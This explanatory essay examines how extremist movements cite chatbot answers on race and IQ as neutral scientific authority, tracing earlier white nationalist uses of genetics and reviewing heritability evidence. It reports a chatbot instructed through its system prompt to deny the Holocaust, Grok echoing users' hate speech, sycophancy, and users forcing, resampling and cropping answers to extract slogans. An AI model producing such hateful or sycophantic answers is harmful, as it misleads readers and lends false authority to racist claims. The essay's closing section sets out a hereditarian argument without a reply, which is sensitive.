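# How extremist movements cite chatbot answers as neutral scientific authority

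## What does it mean to cite a chatbot as a neutral scientific authority?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok let people converse with a large language model. Companies train the model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer as an assistant. People ask chatbots about nearly everything, including politics, and some post the answers online to settle arguments. Members of extremist movements ask a chatbot a loaded question, keep the answer they like and circulate it as an impartial machine's answer. White nationalist claims about race and intelligence are the main case, but people have also done this with claims about Jews, immigration and the Holocaust.

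In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot whether IQ is heritable and whether average IQ scores differ between racial groups in the United States, and demands a yes-or-no answer with no disclaimers. The chatbot replies, "Yes to both, but neither fact shows that genes cause the difference between the groups." The user posts a screenshot of only the first three words, without the question, under the caption "Even the AI admits that race differences in intelligence are genetic."

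The screenshot is genuine, and the chatbot's three words correctly answered the question. But the caption makes the claim that the rest of the reply warned against. The user first used elicitation, which means wording, framing or repeating a question to get a particular answer. The user then used cropping, which means circulating part of an answer without the question, the qualifications or the rest of the conversation.

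The trick also depends on the word "heritable", which is easily mistaken for a synonym of "genetic". Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic variation, within one population in one range of environments. Geneticists write it as h² = V(G) / V(P), where V(G) is the variance associated with genetic differences and V(P) is the total variance of the trait. The ratio can change while everyone's genes stay the same. If a country gave all its children equally good schools, schooling would account for less of the variation in test scores, and the heritability of the scores would rise. Because both variances are measured within one population, the ratio cannot explain why two populations have different averages.

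A few other terms come up often in this dispute. Race science is work claiming that races are biological kinds ranked by inborn traits such as intelligence; most geneticists reject it. Hereditarianism here means the view that average IQ differences between racial groups are substantially genetic in origin. An online movement that promotes hereditarian claims calls its subject human biodiversity, or HBD, a label it took from anthropology. A polygenic score predicts a trait from many small genetic associations. To compute one, a researcher counts how many copies of each variant a person carries (none, one or two), multiplies each count by a weight from earlier studies and adds up the results.

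### How a chatbot produces an answer

Chatbot training starts with text from books, papers, news, web pages and forum posts. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Predicting so much material well requires a lot of knowledge about the world, which is why the answers are so often right. But the material includes both genetics textbooks and racist message boards, and prediction alone rewards likely sentences whether or not they are true.

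The next stage is assistant training. Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, described two common methods in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the replies they want. In reinforcement learning, they give replies numerical scores, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The calm, organised, slightly professorial manner of most chatbots comes largely from this stage, as does their habit of declining some requests. Their manner is much the same when the content is wrong. This stage can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user seems to hold.

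An operator can also decide a chatbot's answer in advance through the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. Gilbert reports in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that when Gab, a far-right social network, launched its own chatbots, the default one's instructions included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated." Anyone who asked that chatbot about the Holocaust was therefore getting a position Gab had chosen. A system prompt can also let a model avoid a forced verdict. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces one from xAI, the developer of Grok, which allows the model to ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan response. xAI had evidently considered that users might demand a yes-or-no answer.

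Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages or posts while answering and can draw on and cite them. The answer is then only as reliable as the pages and posts it retrieves. Grok draws on live discussion on the social network X (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026, *Asking Grok*), so its account of a dispute there may rest partly on posts by the people involved.

A chatbot's answer also depends on the user's wording and the earlier conversation. After Grok posted a run of antisemitic messages in July 2025, the Grok account attributed them to an instruction to follow the "tone and context" of the user. According to its explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, this had led Grok to reinforce leanings already present in the thread, including hate speech. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this in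 about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok. When users swore at Grok, it sometimes swore back while giving an ordinary factual explanation. Toxic replies were rare, and most were crude rather than ideological, but they show how much a reply can adapt to the person asking.

Finally, chance affects which reply a user gets. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different replies. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain reply one time in ten. A user who asks twenty times, in fresh conversations, has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, of seeing that reply at least once, and can then post it without the others.

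A chatbot's answer differs from a measurement. A thermometer reading is worth citing because it depends on the temperature and not on what the person holding it hopes to see. Nobody tested a child or sequenced a genome to produce the invented answer "Yes to both", and a different question would have produced a different screenshot. Two chatbots also often disagree about the same claim. *@Grok Is This True?*, an analysis of 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests on X, compared Grok with Perplexity, another chatbot available there. On posts that both had rated, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 percent of the time on a sample of 100 posts.

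The reply is also not an expert finding, which requires someone to examine evidence by a method that others can repeat and criticise. A chatbot can report such a finding accurately, as the invented one did, and good models routinely do. The authority then belongs to the study, so the study is the right source to cite. Some chatbots can also analyse a dataset on request, which at least gives others an analysis to check, whereas a cropped "yes" gives them nothing to check.

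### Four uses of an answer

The simplest way to cite a chatbot as an authority is to treat its answer as a verdict. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, X users asked it to name, in one word, the group chiefly responsible for mass migration to the West. Grok answered "Jews." The question assumes that some group is to blame, and the one-word limit leaves almost no room to dispute that. Andrew Torba, the head of Gab, told his followers that artificial general intelligence had arrived and congratulated xAI (Tufekci, 2025, *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*).

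Torba seems to understand how much authority such an answer carries. The Antisemitism Research Center, part of an advocacy group, quotes him as writing that most people "believe whatever the AI model tells them is true." *When AI goes full Nazi*, from the Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian charity, describes an older habit that racists call "noticing", in which they claim only to be pointing out a fact and so disown the judgement that comes with it. A chatbot's answer suits this habit because the poster can attribute the observation itself to the machine.

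Some people instead ask a chatbot for studies and cite the list it gives them. This is often sensible, since a reader can look the studies up. But a list can mix sound work with race science, or describe a sound paper wrongly, and the poster can still present it as what the literature contains. According to Jewish Louisville's *You can't always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism*, when testers at the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, gave one model a prompt about the Holocaust, it cited an article from the Unz Review, a far-right website, that referred to "Jewish financiers". Because the prompt came from researchers, the case shows that a chatbot can cite a bad source, but not that extremists had gone looking for one.

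A chatbot can be useful to a movement even when it refuses all or part of a request, because people on the far right have treated refusals as proof that somebody is suppressing the truth. The best evidence comes from *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024), which draws on monitoring of Gab, 4chan, 8chan and far-right publications between April and July 2023. Users there spoke of "Tay's Law", a supposed law that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist. It is named after a Microsoft chatbot that 4chan users goaded into racist posts within hours of its release in 2016. On this view, safeguards prevent AI from becoming white supremacist, and many of the users blamed Jews for those safeguards. The monitoring is more than three years old and gives themes rather than counts, but it covers extremists themselves, which almost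 none of the larger studies do.

A chatbot's refusal shows that a company trained or instructed it to decline, not whether the claim in question is true. Chatbots decline to explain how to make nerve agents, where the information would be accurate, and to write Holocaust denial, which would be false. Treating refusals as evidence of suppressed truth is also convenient for Torba. In January 2023 he complained that every model he had worked with was skewed towards a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview". Two and a half years later one of them gave him an answer he liked, and he congratulated its makers. No answer could count against him if he accepts the ones he likes as true and dismisses the others as censorship.

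The remaining use is subtler because it starts from real research. Models have measurable biases, and some people treat the measurements as proof of a conspiracy. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, gave models a long series of forced choices between saving some number of people from one country and some number from another, and inferred that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a follow-up test in which GPT-4o again favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but consistently rated the lives as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Other models also choose neutral answers when they are available. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they took it between 48 and 100 percent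 of the time.

The forced-choice ranking is still a real regularity, and it would matter if somebody built a system that forced such choices, but it is far from establishing a motive. Tree of Woe, who titled a Substack essay *Your AI Hates You*, suspects biased fine-tuning but concedes that this is "just conjecture". Nothing marks Tree of Woe as an extremist. The users whom Koblentz-Stenzler monitored made no such concession. They ran their own "research" on ChatGPT, shared the results as confirmation of bias, and in many cases had already decided whom to blame.

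### Extremists, partisans and people with a question

In *Extremism*, Berger (2018) calls a belief extremist when it holds that the believer's own group can never thrive or even survive without hostile action against an out-group. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks to discrimination to genocide. Governments can be extremist too, and Berger includes the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation as an example. An extremist movement, then, consists of people who share and promote such a belief. White nationalism qualifies when it holds that white people can survive only by excluding or subordinating others. Hereditarianism is a claim about the causes of test scores and contains no call to act against anyone, so it is not extremist by itself. It becomes part of an extremist ideology when people use it to justify calls for hostile action.

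Ordinary partisanship falls outside the definition, because a party that competes under agreed rules can win without persecuting the losers. But partisans of every kind also cite chatbots. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with legal claims because their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank five presidents on antisemitism. On the other side, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism asked Grok about its owner, Elon Musk, and published the unflattering replies as *Elon Musk’s Own AI Thinks He’s “Dangerous”*. It too was treating a chatbot's answer as a verdict, and its headline is no better as evidence than Torba's post.

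The habit is common among the general public too. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, classified 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok on X from August to November 2025. Users sought support for their own argument in 18.9 percent of them and asked for a fact-check in 21.7 percent, with some exchanges counted as both. Bobek and colleagues studied 169,137 prompts in many languages from spring 2025 and classed 17.8 percent as verification and 12.5 percent as debate. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. These figures cover everyone who summoned the bots and don't separate out extremists, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the traffic comes from organised movements.

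They do include many people who simply want to know. Someone who has just come across a claim about race and IQ, and finds it troubling, plausible or both, may well ask a chatbot whether it is true. That person differs from a propagandist mainly afterwards, in whether the answer could change their mind and whether they keep its qualifications if they repeat it. Little of this is visible in the question. A teacher checking something a pupil said in class could type the invented user's question word for word, except perhaps for the ban on disclaimers.

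## How did white nationalists claim scientific authority before chatbots?

In the late 1970s the National Front, a British neofascist party, distributed pamphlets stating that "scientists say that races are born different in all sorts of ways". The pamphlets cited Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, two psychologists who argued that genes could explain IQ differences between racial groups. *Spread This Like Wildfire!* (Carlson, 2022) recounts that the biologist Steven Rose wrote to the journal *Nature* in 1978, calling on both men to dissociate themselves from the party. They did, but by 1980 the party's publications were citing the biologists E. O. Wilson, Richard Dawkins and John Maynard Smith. Maynard Smith wrote to *Nature* in response that nothing in modern evolutionary biology ruled out a racially integrated society.

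"Scientists say" served much the same purpose in those pamphlets as "Even the AI admits" does in the invented caption. But the party needed real scientists to quote, and those scientists could object. The internet later let white nationalists make much more of the scientific case themselves.

*How White nationalists mobilize genetics* (Panofsky, Dasgupta and Iturriaga, 2021) describes how white nationalists used genetics to claim scientific authority. The researchers used ethnographic methods, observing online communities and interpreting what participants were trying to do. They studied discussions of ancestry tests on Stormfront, a white nationalist forum; the websites and blogs of the human biodiversity movement; and OpenPsych, a group of online journals run largely by amateurs. They chose these places because racial genetics was thriving there, so the study shows how the techniques work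 but not how common they are or how many people they persuade. Stormfront's users call themselves white nationalists, while many human biodiversity bloggers and OpenPsych authors say they have no political aim.

### Explaining away an ancestry result

Companies that sell ancestry tests compare a customer's DNA with reference groups and report percentages by region. White nationalists were already taking these tests enthusiastically when, after the white nationalist riot in Charlottesville in 2017, one commentator jokingly suggested buying them for neo-Nazis to reveal their mixed ancestry. On Stormfront, users who posted results showing roughly 30 percent or more non-European ancestry could expect abuse. When the percentage was small, other users mostly helped them explain it away.

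In one thread from 2010, a woman wrote that a company had assigned her adopted sister to haplogroup L3, which is of African origin. (A haplogroup is a branch of a family tree traced through one line of descent, here the mitochondrial DNA that mothers pass to their children.) One user told her not to trust the tests, claiming they existed to prove that nobody is fully white. Another explained that all maternal lines outside Africa probably descend from L3, and that mitochondrial DNA has no effect on skin colour and only about 16,000 base pairs, compared with 3 billion in the rest of the genome.

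Most of that lesson is correct. A maternal line is also a tiny part of anyone's ancestry, since it leads to only one of the 1,024 places in the family tree ten generations back. But users make such arguments selectively. Another Stormfront user, whose results added up to "100% white", celebrated without raising any of them. Torba judged chatbots' answers in the same one-sided way.

The thread later turned into an unresolved dispute about whether a white-looking woman with an African or Asian haplogroup should count as white. Panofsky and colleagues think such arguments strengthen the movement anyway, because participants teach each other genetics and practise using it.

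### Nine hundred references and no author

The anthropologist Jonathan Marks introduced the phrase "human biodiversity" in 1995 to argue that human differences are both biological and cultural, and that sorting people into a few continental races describes those differences badly. The online movement used the phrase to make nearly the opposite claim, that races are real biological units whose genes explain their behaviour. According to the journalist Angela Saini, whom Panofsky and colleagues cite, the movement began in the late 1990s with a private email list that Steve Sailer, a writer for far-right outlets, ran for sympathetic scholars.

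The movement's central website is little more than a reading list of over 900 articles and essays in about 20 categories, from IQ and crime to religion and animal breeding. It lists papers from *Science* alongside articles from white nationalist websites and the work of J. Philippe Rushton, a psychologist whose former university disavowed his race research. Few visitors will read more than a handful, but anyone can see how long the list is. When an opponent in an online argument demands a citation, a user can paste in several from the list.

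The length of such a list is a poor measure of the strength of the case. A finding supports hereditarianism over an environmental explanation only if it was more likely to turn up under hereditarianism. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | A), where E is the finding, H is the hereditarian explanation and A is the alternative. If the finding is equally likely under both explanations, the ratio is 1, and the combined ratio for 900 independent findings like it is 1⁹⁰⁰, which is still 1. Much of the literature on the heritability of IQ within one population has a ratio close to 1, since both sides can accept its findings.

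In a 2005 review, Rushton and Jensen sorted the evidence into ten categories and added up scores for each side, giving hereditarianism 17 and the purely cultural explanation −7. The psychologist Richard Nisbett replied that almost none of that evidence could decide between the two.

The site also hides who is behind it, crediting its design to a "James Wilson" and giving no contact details. One pseudonymous blogger, @hbdchick, denies that human biodiversity is a movement and calls it simply the biologically based diversity among human populations. Anonymity protects people from the consequences of holding unpopular views. But Panofsky and colleagues think it also gives their claims some of science's authority, because a scientific fact is supposed to hold no matter who states it. They put the implied message as "This is knowledge, not perspective," though in real science readers can find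 out who did the work and how.

### Red pills

Panofsky and colleagues explain white nationalists' interest in science by what the movement calls metapolitics. The historian Alexandra Minna Stern describes this as the work that comes before politics, in which white nationalists first try to win over white Americans' hearts and minds and expect large social changes to follow. In practice, they try to change which opinions about race sound respectable and whom people trust to judge those opinions. They make progress when someone comes to believe that universities are hiding the truth about race and intelligence, even if that person's vote stays the same.

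A "red pill" is anything that causes such a conversion. The name comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which the hero takes a red pill and discovers that the world he knew was an illusion. Many red pills are ready-made images for use in arguments, such as old anthropological portraits of racial "types", pictures of dog breeds and charts from genetics papers.

Carlson, a population geneticist, traced one of these charts to a 2010 paper by Xing and colleagues in the journal *Genomics*. The chart comes from principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's genetic data vary most and plots each person along two of them. People with similar genomes appear close together, but the picture can change considerably depending on the researcher's choices. Somebody added a large red title, "The Genetic Reality of Race", and put the paper's real title below it in much smaller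 type. Somebody, possibly the same person, also added a note to the legend saying that "America" meant the population before Europeans arrived, but the data points were unchanged. A reader who looks up the citation will find a real paper with the original chart, but the added title conflicts with the paper's own interpretation.

Carlson found over a thousand posts with this image across eight years on 4chan, an anonymous and largely unmoderated forum. The same version circulated on Reddit and Twitter. The count doesn't show how many people posted the image, and nobody can tell how many of them were committed white nationalists or just wanted to provoke.

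Some red pills are much longer, such as the enormous essays on race, crime and IQ on a blog called The Alternative Hypothesis. The essays include tables that the blog's writers compile from published research. Panofsky and colleagues report that some of these tables misrepresent their sources. They learned this from a geneticist, Kevin Bird, but most readers have no such expert to ask.

### Journals of their own

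Some members of the movement found the old race science a burden. Users on 4chan complained that citing Rushton was useless because opponents immediately dismissed both him and them as racist. Much of that literature also predated modern genomics. A group of amateurs who had trouble publishing in academic journals responded by founding OpenPsych, a set of three journals covering behavioural genetics, psychology and the social sciences.

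OpenPsych reviews papers in public. An author posts a draft, reviewers criticise it, the author answers, and the whole exchange stays online with the finished article. Its editors argue that this is closer to scientific ideals than the secretive reviewing of ordinary journals, which did not prevent psychology from publishing many findings that failed to replicate. They have a point about ordinary journals, but open review depends on who does the reviewing. When Panofsky and colleagues examined OpenPsych, its board had 13 members, of whom two were anonymous and about five were university professors. OpenPsych has published a book-length defence of race as a biological concept by John Fuerst, and a paper by Davide Piffer and Emil Kirkegaard arguing that natural selection gave races different levels of intelligence.

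Members of the group have also published in established journals. In 2019 a paper by Kirkegaard and three co-authors in *Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences* used polygenic scores to argue that genes give Jews an IQ advantage over Catholics and Lutherans. Other researchers pointed out that, taken literally, the scores implied a Jewish average four standard deviations above everyone else's (60 points on the usual IQ scale). The real average was only slightly higher than other groups'. Panofsky and colleagues observe that even this rebuttal helped the amateurs, because leading experts had now argued with them in public. But silence would have left the paper unanswered.

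Conferences pose the same problem. Undark's *In Genetics, a Tense Coexistence of Mainstream and Fringe Views* (2025) reports that the geneticist Abdel Abdellaoui withdrew from a keynote at the International Society for Intelligence Research in 2022 after learning that Kirkegaard would also speak. The society dropped Kirkegaard and Abdellaoui gave the lecture, but Kirkegaard was back on the programme two years later.

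### The Buffalo manifesto

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had posted a 180-page manifesto that appeared to imitate an academic monograph, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Must Consider the Risk of Racist Misappropriation of Research*. Scientific American's *A Field at a Crossroads* counts 25 peer-reviewed studies among the manifesto's citations. Some were fringe works by Rushton and others, but many were mainstream genetics papers that made no claims about racial superiority.

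The manifesto reversed at least one finding. It cited a 1998 study as proof that a genetic variant linked to high IQ was especially common in Europeans. Mark Thomas, a geneticist at University College London, said researchers had thought the variant was linked to low IQ. So if the variant was especially common in Europeans, the study counted against the gunman's argument.

White nationalists alarmed geneticists most by citing a 2018 paper in *Nature Genetics*, which found 1,271 genetic variants associated with years of schooling in a study of more than 1.1 million people of European ancestry. The researchers also published a 27-page list of questions and answers explaining why using the results to compare races would be meaningless. About six weeks later, a 4chan user claimed that the paper's supplementary data contained proof of racial differences and asked for somebody to run the numbers.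 Within two hours, another user had looked up some of the variants in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of DNA from 26 populations, and posted a table of 15 that supposedly raised intelligence and were more common in Europeans than in Africans.

The table listed only variants that met both conditions, so it was bound to favour Europeans. Its compiler made other scientific errors too, but the table was popular on 4chan. "This is a good red-pill", one user replied, and urged others to download it before somebody shut down the references. Five days later, a version with more than 200 variants appeared, which 4chan users reposted over 500 times in the next four years. Carlson counted more than 5,100 posts of the table in all its variations.

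One version of the table appeared as a screenshot in the gunman's manifesto. Panofsky told Undark, which first published *A Field at a Crossroads*, that the gunman had taken "prepackaged, meme-ified research objects" from blogs, Reddit and 4chan and inserted them. Daniel Benjamin, who co-wrote the *Nature Genetics* paper, learned only after the murders that the table existed. Warnings had been online for nearly four years by then, but they were in a separate document, and the people sharing the table had no reason to include them.

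### What geneticists proposed, and who objected

Some of the proposals would make research harder to misuse. In *Confronting the "Weaponization" of Genetics by Racists Online and Elsewhere*, Panofsky, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) urge geneticists to change routine practices that encourage eugenic thinking, respond to misuse where it spreads, and reform the professional habits that have let it thrive. One of those routine practices is sorting people by continent, which makes genetic groups look like the old races. Eighteen of the manifesto's 25 studies did this in some form. Geneticists can avoid these categories by calculating how similar two people's genomes are, but Benjamin told Undark that these methods were still in development and that "researchers want labels".

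Other proposals concern communication. A working group convened by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, recommends building caveats into graphs, according to the center's *New Report Makes Recommendations on Controversial Genetics Research*. This seems more promising than another list of questions and answers, since a caveat inside a graph stays with it unless somebody edits it out. Lala, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience*, would start earlier, in schools. They cite evidence that lessons on simple one-gene traits can encourage students to think that genes alone determine what people are like, and that teaching how many genes and the environment act together protects against this. Carlson doubts that funders and journals will reform themselves, and wants scientists to track who uses their research and to organise with teachers and community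 groups against its misuse.

The fiercest argument is about access to data. By September 2021 the consortium that ran the schooling study had put its newest results behind a login, which required an institutional email address and a promise not to compare ancestral groups. Kirkegaard complained on his blog, and others objected too. Hugh-Jones (2022), in *On Nazis who read genetics*, has no sympathy for Kirkegaard's views but calls the restriction shameful and foolish. He argues that scientists normally criticise bad analyses rather than ban them in advance. He warns that somebody on the edge of a far-right group who sees a striking genetic chart, then hears that the experts are hiding their data, will probably conclude that the experts have something to hide.

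Hugh-Jones also thinks geneticists overstate their case by calling comparisons between populations impossible when they mean very difficult. He warns that once scientists can stop research for being dangerous, they will sometimes use that power for worse reasons. In City Journal, James Lee, first author on the 2018 schooling study, made a related complaint about the US National Institutes of Health. He argued that because taxpayers paid for the agency's genetic database, the agency must not grant or refuse access based on what a researcher wants to study.

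These are serious objections, and the one about trust fits Koblentz-Stenzler's finding that far-right users took chatbot refusals as proof of suppression. But the 4chan user who expected somebody to shut down the references wrote in 2018, when anyone could download the data without restriction, so openness had not prevented the story about suppression. Restriction also has a weakness, because it cannot recall data that people have already copied. Its supporters can still point to later cases such as the one in The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026). Which policy does less harm is partly an empirical question, and neither side offers data on how many people each policy drives towards the far right.

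Few critics of the misuse want to ban the research outright. Erik Parens, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, sympathises with the impulse but argues against a ban. Undark reports that the center's working group, which he helped to convene, also refused to assume that comparisons between groups would remain scientifically meaningless forever, and said that societies would have to weigh the social risks against the value of the knowledge. In 2025 the center's own journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, published *Genetics and Scientific Values*, a reply by te Nijenhuis, Pesta and Fuerst to Panofsky's 2024 essay. Fuerst also wrote OpenPsych's book-length defence of biological race.

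### What a chatbot adds

Panofsky and colleagues published their 2021 study before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show how much of this activity has moved to chatbots. But it does make clear what a chatbot could offer, most obviously speed. The user who made the 4chan table needed two hours and had to know where to find two datasets and how to match them. Anyone can now get a paragraph on the same subject, with references, from a chatbot in seconds.

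A chatbot also has no record in race science that could discredit it. Opponents knew Rushton's name, and the human biodiversity website needed a "James Wilson" to stand in for its author. Most chatbots come from large companies with no visible tie to white nationalism, so a favourable answer looks like an outsider's opinion.

A chatbot can also respond to an opponent's exact words, at any length and in any tone, and the user can ask for another answer if they don't like the first. Somebody who posts the chart with the red title can't adapt it to what the opponent says next.

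Repeated chatbot answers don't change the evidence about race and intelligence, just as 5,100 posts added no evidence to the 2018 study. People still have to choose what to spread and find an audience for it. They also face a new difficulty, because a chatbot's answer can contradict their claims. On 4chan, the warning against racial comparisons was in a 27-page document that nobody had to open, but a chatbot may put the same warning right after the sentence they want to share, so they have to crop it out.

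## What does genetics say about the race claims chatbots are asked to confirm?

People who ask chatbots about race and IQ often conflate four claims: that IQ is heritable within populations, that average scores differ between racial groups, that human genetic variation follows geography, and that genes cause the score gaps. The evidence for the first three is good, but even together they don't show that genes cause the gaps, and geneticists currently have no reliable way to test that.

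### What the evidence supports

Twin studies estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. These studies put the heritability of cognitive ability at about 0.2 in infancy and 0.6 in adulthood, according to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026). *Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status are partially genetic* (2026) gives a figure as high as 0.8 for late adulthood.

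Other researchers use DNA to check whether people with more similar genomes also have more similar scores. Malawsky and colleagues used this method on 6,495 British children and estimated a heritability of 0.46 at age 4 and 0.56 at age 16, though the rise could be chance. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They estimated a heritability of 0.33 for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. Comparing relatives in the same database gave 0.41. The Biobank's test is short, and people's scores on two sittings correlate at only about 0.6, so correcting for random error would raise the 0.33 estimate to about 0.54.

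The Biobank estimate also depended heavily on where people were born. The geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025) that the study's figures for IQ and education fell from 48–61 percent to 32–34 percent after adjustment for ancestry and birthplace, while the figure for height barely changed. People in different parts of Britain differ slightly in their DNA and also in their schools and jobs, so a regional advantage can appear in the estimate as a genetic one. This happened among people of European ancestry in a single country, whose environments are much more alike than those of people on different continents.

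Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate the heritability of the average trait by roughly a factor of two. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that partisans on both sides think the Biobank study settled the question but disagree about what it showed. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer warns against treating heritability as a biological constant that better studies will eventually measure precisely. But a chatbot that calls IQ heritable is right, and nobody's argument in this dispute depends on heritability being zero.

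Average IQ scores also differ between racial groups in the United States. The gap between Black and white Americans was about 15 points for much of the twentieth century, and researchers disagree about how far it has narrowed since. Comparisons between whole countries are much less reliable because many rely on the psychologist Richard Lynn's national IQ figures.

The geographic claim is also true, but more modest than it sounds. Any two people's genomes are about 99.9 percent identical, and Scientific American reports that only 10 to 15 percent of the remaining variation lies between continental populations. The geneticist Richard Lewontin measured this split in 1972 and concluded that racial classification had no genetic justification. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards objected that one can still tell which continent a person's ancestors came from by combining many variants, as ancestry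 tests do. *Diversity and its causes* replies that a partial match between genetic variation and continents doesn't vindicate the old theory of racial types, which treated a few visible traits as a guide to the whole genome.

Two populations can have the same average genetic value for IQ even if IQ is heritable and their gene frequencies differ. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*. Suppose each copy of either of two variants adds one point to a trait. One variant has a frequency of 70 percent in population A and 30 percent in population B, and the other has the reverse. Everyone has two chances to carry each variant, so the average is 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 2 points in both populations. A list that included only the variant more common in A, like the 4chan user's list of variants more common in Europeans, would seem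 to prove that A was superior.

Kleman and colleagues also simulated two populations for 1,000 generations after they split. The size of the differences in gene frequency was not correlated with the difference in average genetic value. The latter depends on whether the frequency differences mostly raise genetic value in the same population.

### Lewontin's corn

In 1969 Arthur Jensen called it a "not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes were strongly implicated in the test-score gap between Black and white Americans. According to Feldman (2014), in *Echoes of the Past*, Jensen inferred from this that educational programmes in lower-scoring communities could not succeed. That wouldn't follow even if he were right about the genes. Phenylketonuria, for example, is a genetic disease that damages the brain, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents the damage.

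Lewontin answered Jensen with a thought experiment about corn. He imagined sowing two handfuls of genetically varied seed from one sack in separate plots, one with rich soil and one with poor soil, with perfectly uniform conditions within each plot. All the differences in height within a plot must then be genetic, so heritability is 1 in both. The plants in the rich soil still grow taller on average, entirely because of the soil, since both handfuls came from the same sack.

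The behavioural geneticist John DeFries thought Lewontin had picked an extreme case. DeFries used a quantity called between-group heritability, which the animal breeder Jay Lush had developed for comparing families of animals under controlled conditions. It is meant to capture how much of the variation between groups' averages is genetic, and DeFries related it to the ordinary heritability within groups:

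h²(B) ≈ h²(W) × r(1 − t) / t(1 − r)

Here h²(B) is the between-group heritability, h²(W) is the within-group heritability, t is the share of all variation in the trait that lies between the groups, and r is the share of genetic variation that lies between them. If r equals t, the two heritabilities are equal. Jensen cited this relationship repeatedly, and the psychologist Russell Warne has argued that the existence of the equation is enough to refute Lewontin.

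Schraiber and Edge (2024), in *Heritability within groups is uninformative about differences among groups*, show that it doesn't. To know r, a researcher must already know how far apart the groups' genetic averages are, which is the point in dispute. For two groups they also give a simpler formula:

h²(B) = G² / (G + E)²

G is the difference between the groups' average genetic values, and E is the difference due to their environments. Within-group heritability doesn't appear. Schraiber and Edge compare DeFries's equation to the formula that relates a variable's variance to its mean. That formula is correct, but the mean alone isn't enough to calculate the variance.

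Their formula squares the genetic difference between groups, so even a perfect measurement of between-group heritability would not show which group had the genetic advantage. Suppose the gap is 10 points. If genes and environment each contribute 5, the between-group heritability is 5² / 10² = 0.25. If the lower-scoring group instead has a genetic advantage of 5 points and an environmental disadvantage of 15, the result is (−5)² / 10², which is also 0.25.

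### The case for a genetic gap

Hereditarians can accept the corn example and still argue that nothing like it happens with people. Jensen questioned whether a wholly environmental gap was plausible, reasoning that it would require a large, calculable difference between the groups' environments.

IQ scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points, so their variance is 15² = 225. If heritability is 0.5, half of that variance (112.5) is environmental, which gives an environmental standard deviation of √112.5, or about 10.6 points. For environment alone to explain a 10-point gap between two groups, their average environments would have to differ by 10 / 10.6, or about 0.94, standard deviations. If environments follow a bell curve, the average member of the lower-scoring group would then have a worse environment than about 83 percent of the other group.

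Jensen put heritability at about 0.8, which makes the requirement much steeper.

| Heritability | Environmental standard deviation (IQ points) | Environmental difference needed for a 10-point gap (standard deviations) | Environmental difference needed for a 15-point gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 12.3 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 0.50 | 10.6 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 6.7 | 1.49 | 2.24 |

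Given Jensen's heritability estimate, environment alone could explain a 15-point IQ gap only if the average Black American had a worse environment than nearly 99 percent of white Americans, which Jensen found hard to believe.

A hereditarian can strengthen the argument further by pointing out that much of what counts as environment in these calculations is illness, chance events and lucky guesses on the test, which differ even between siblings and average out over a large group. If only a fifth of the total variance came from conditions that could differ systematically between groups, explaining a 10-point gap by environment alone would require the groups to differ by 1.49 standard deviations in those conditions, even with a heritability of 0.5.

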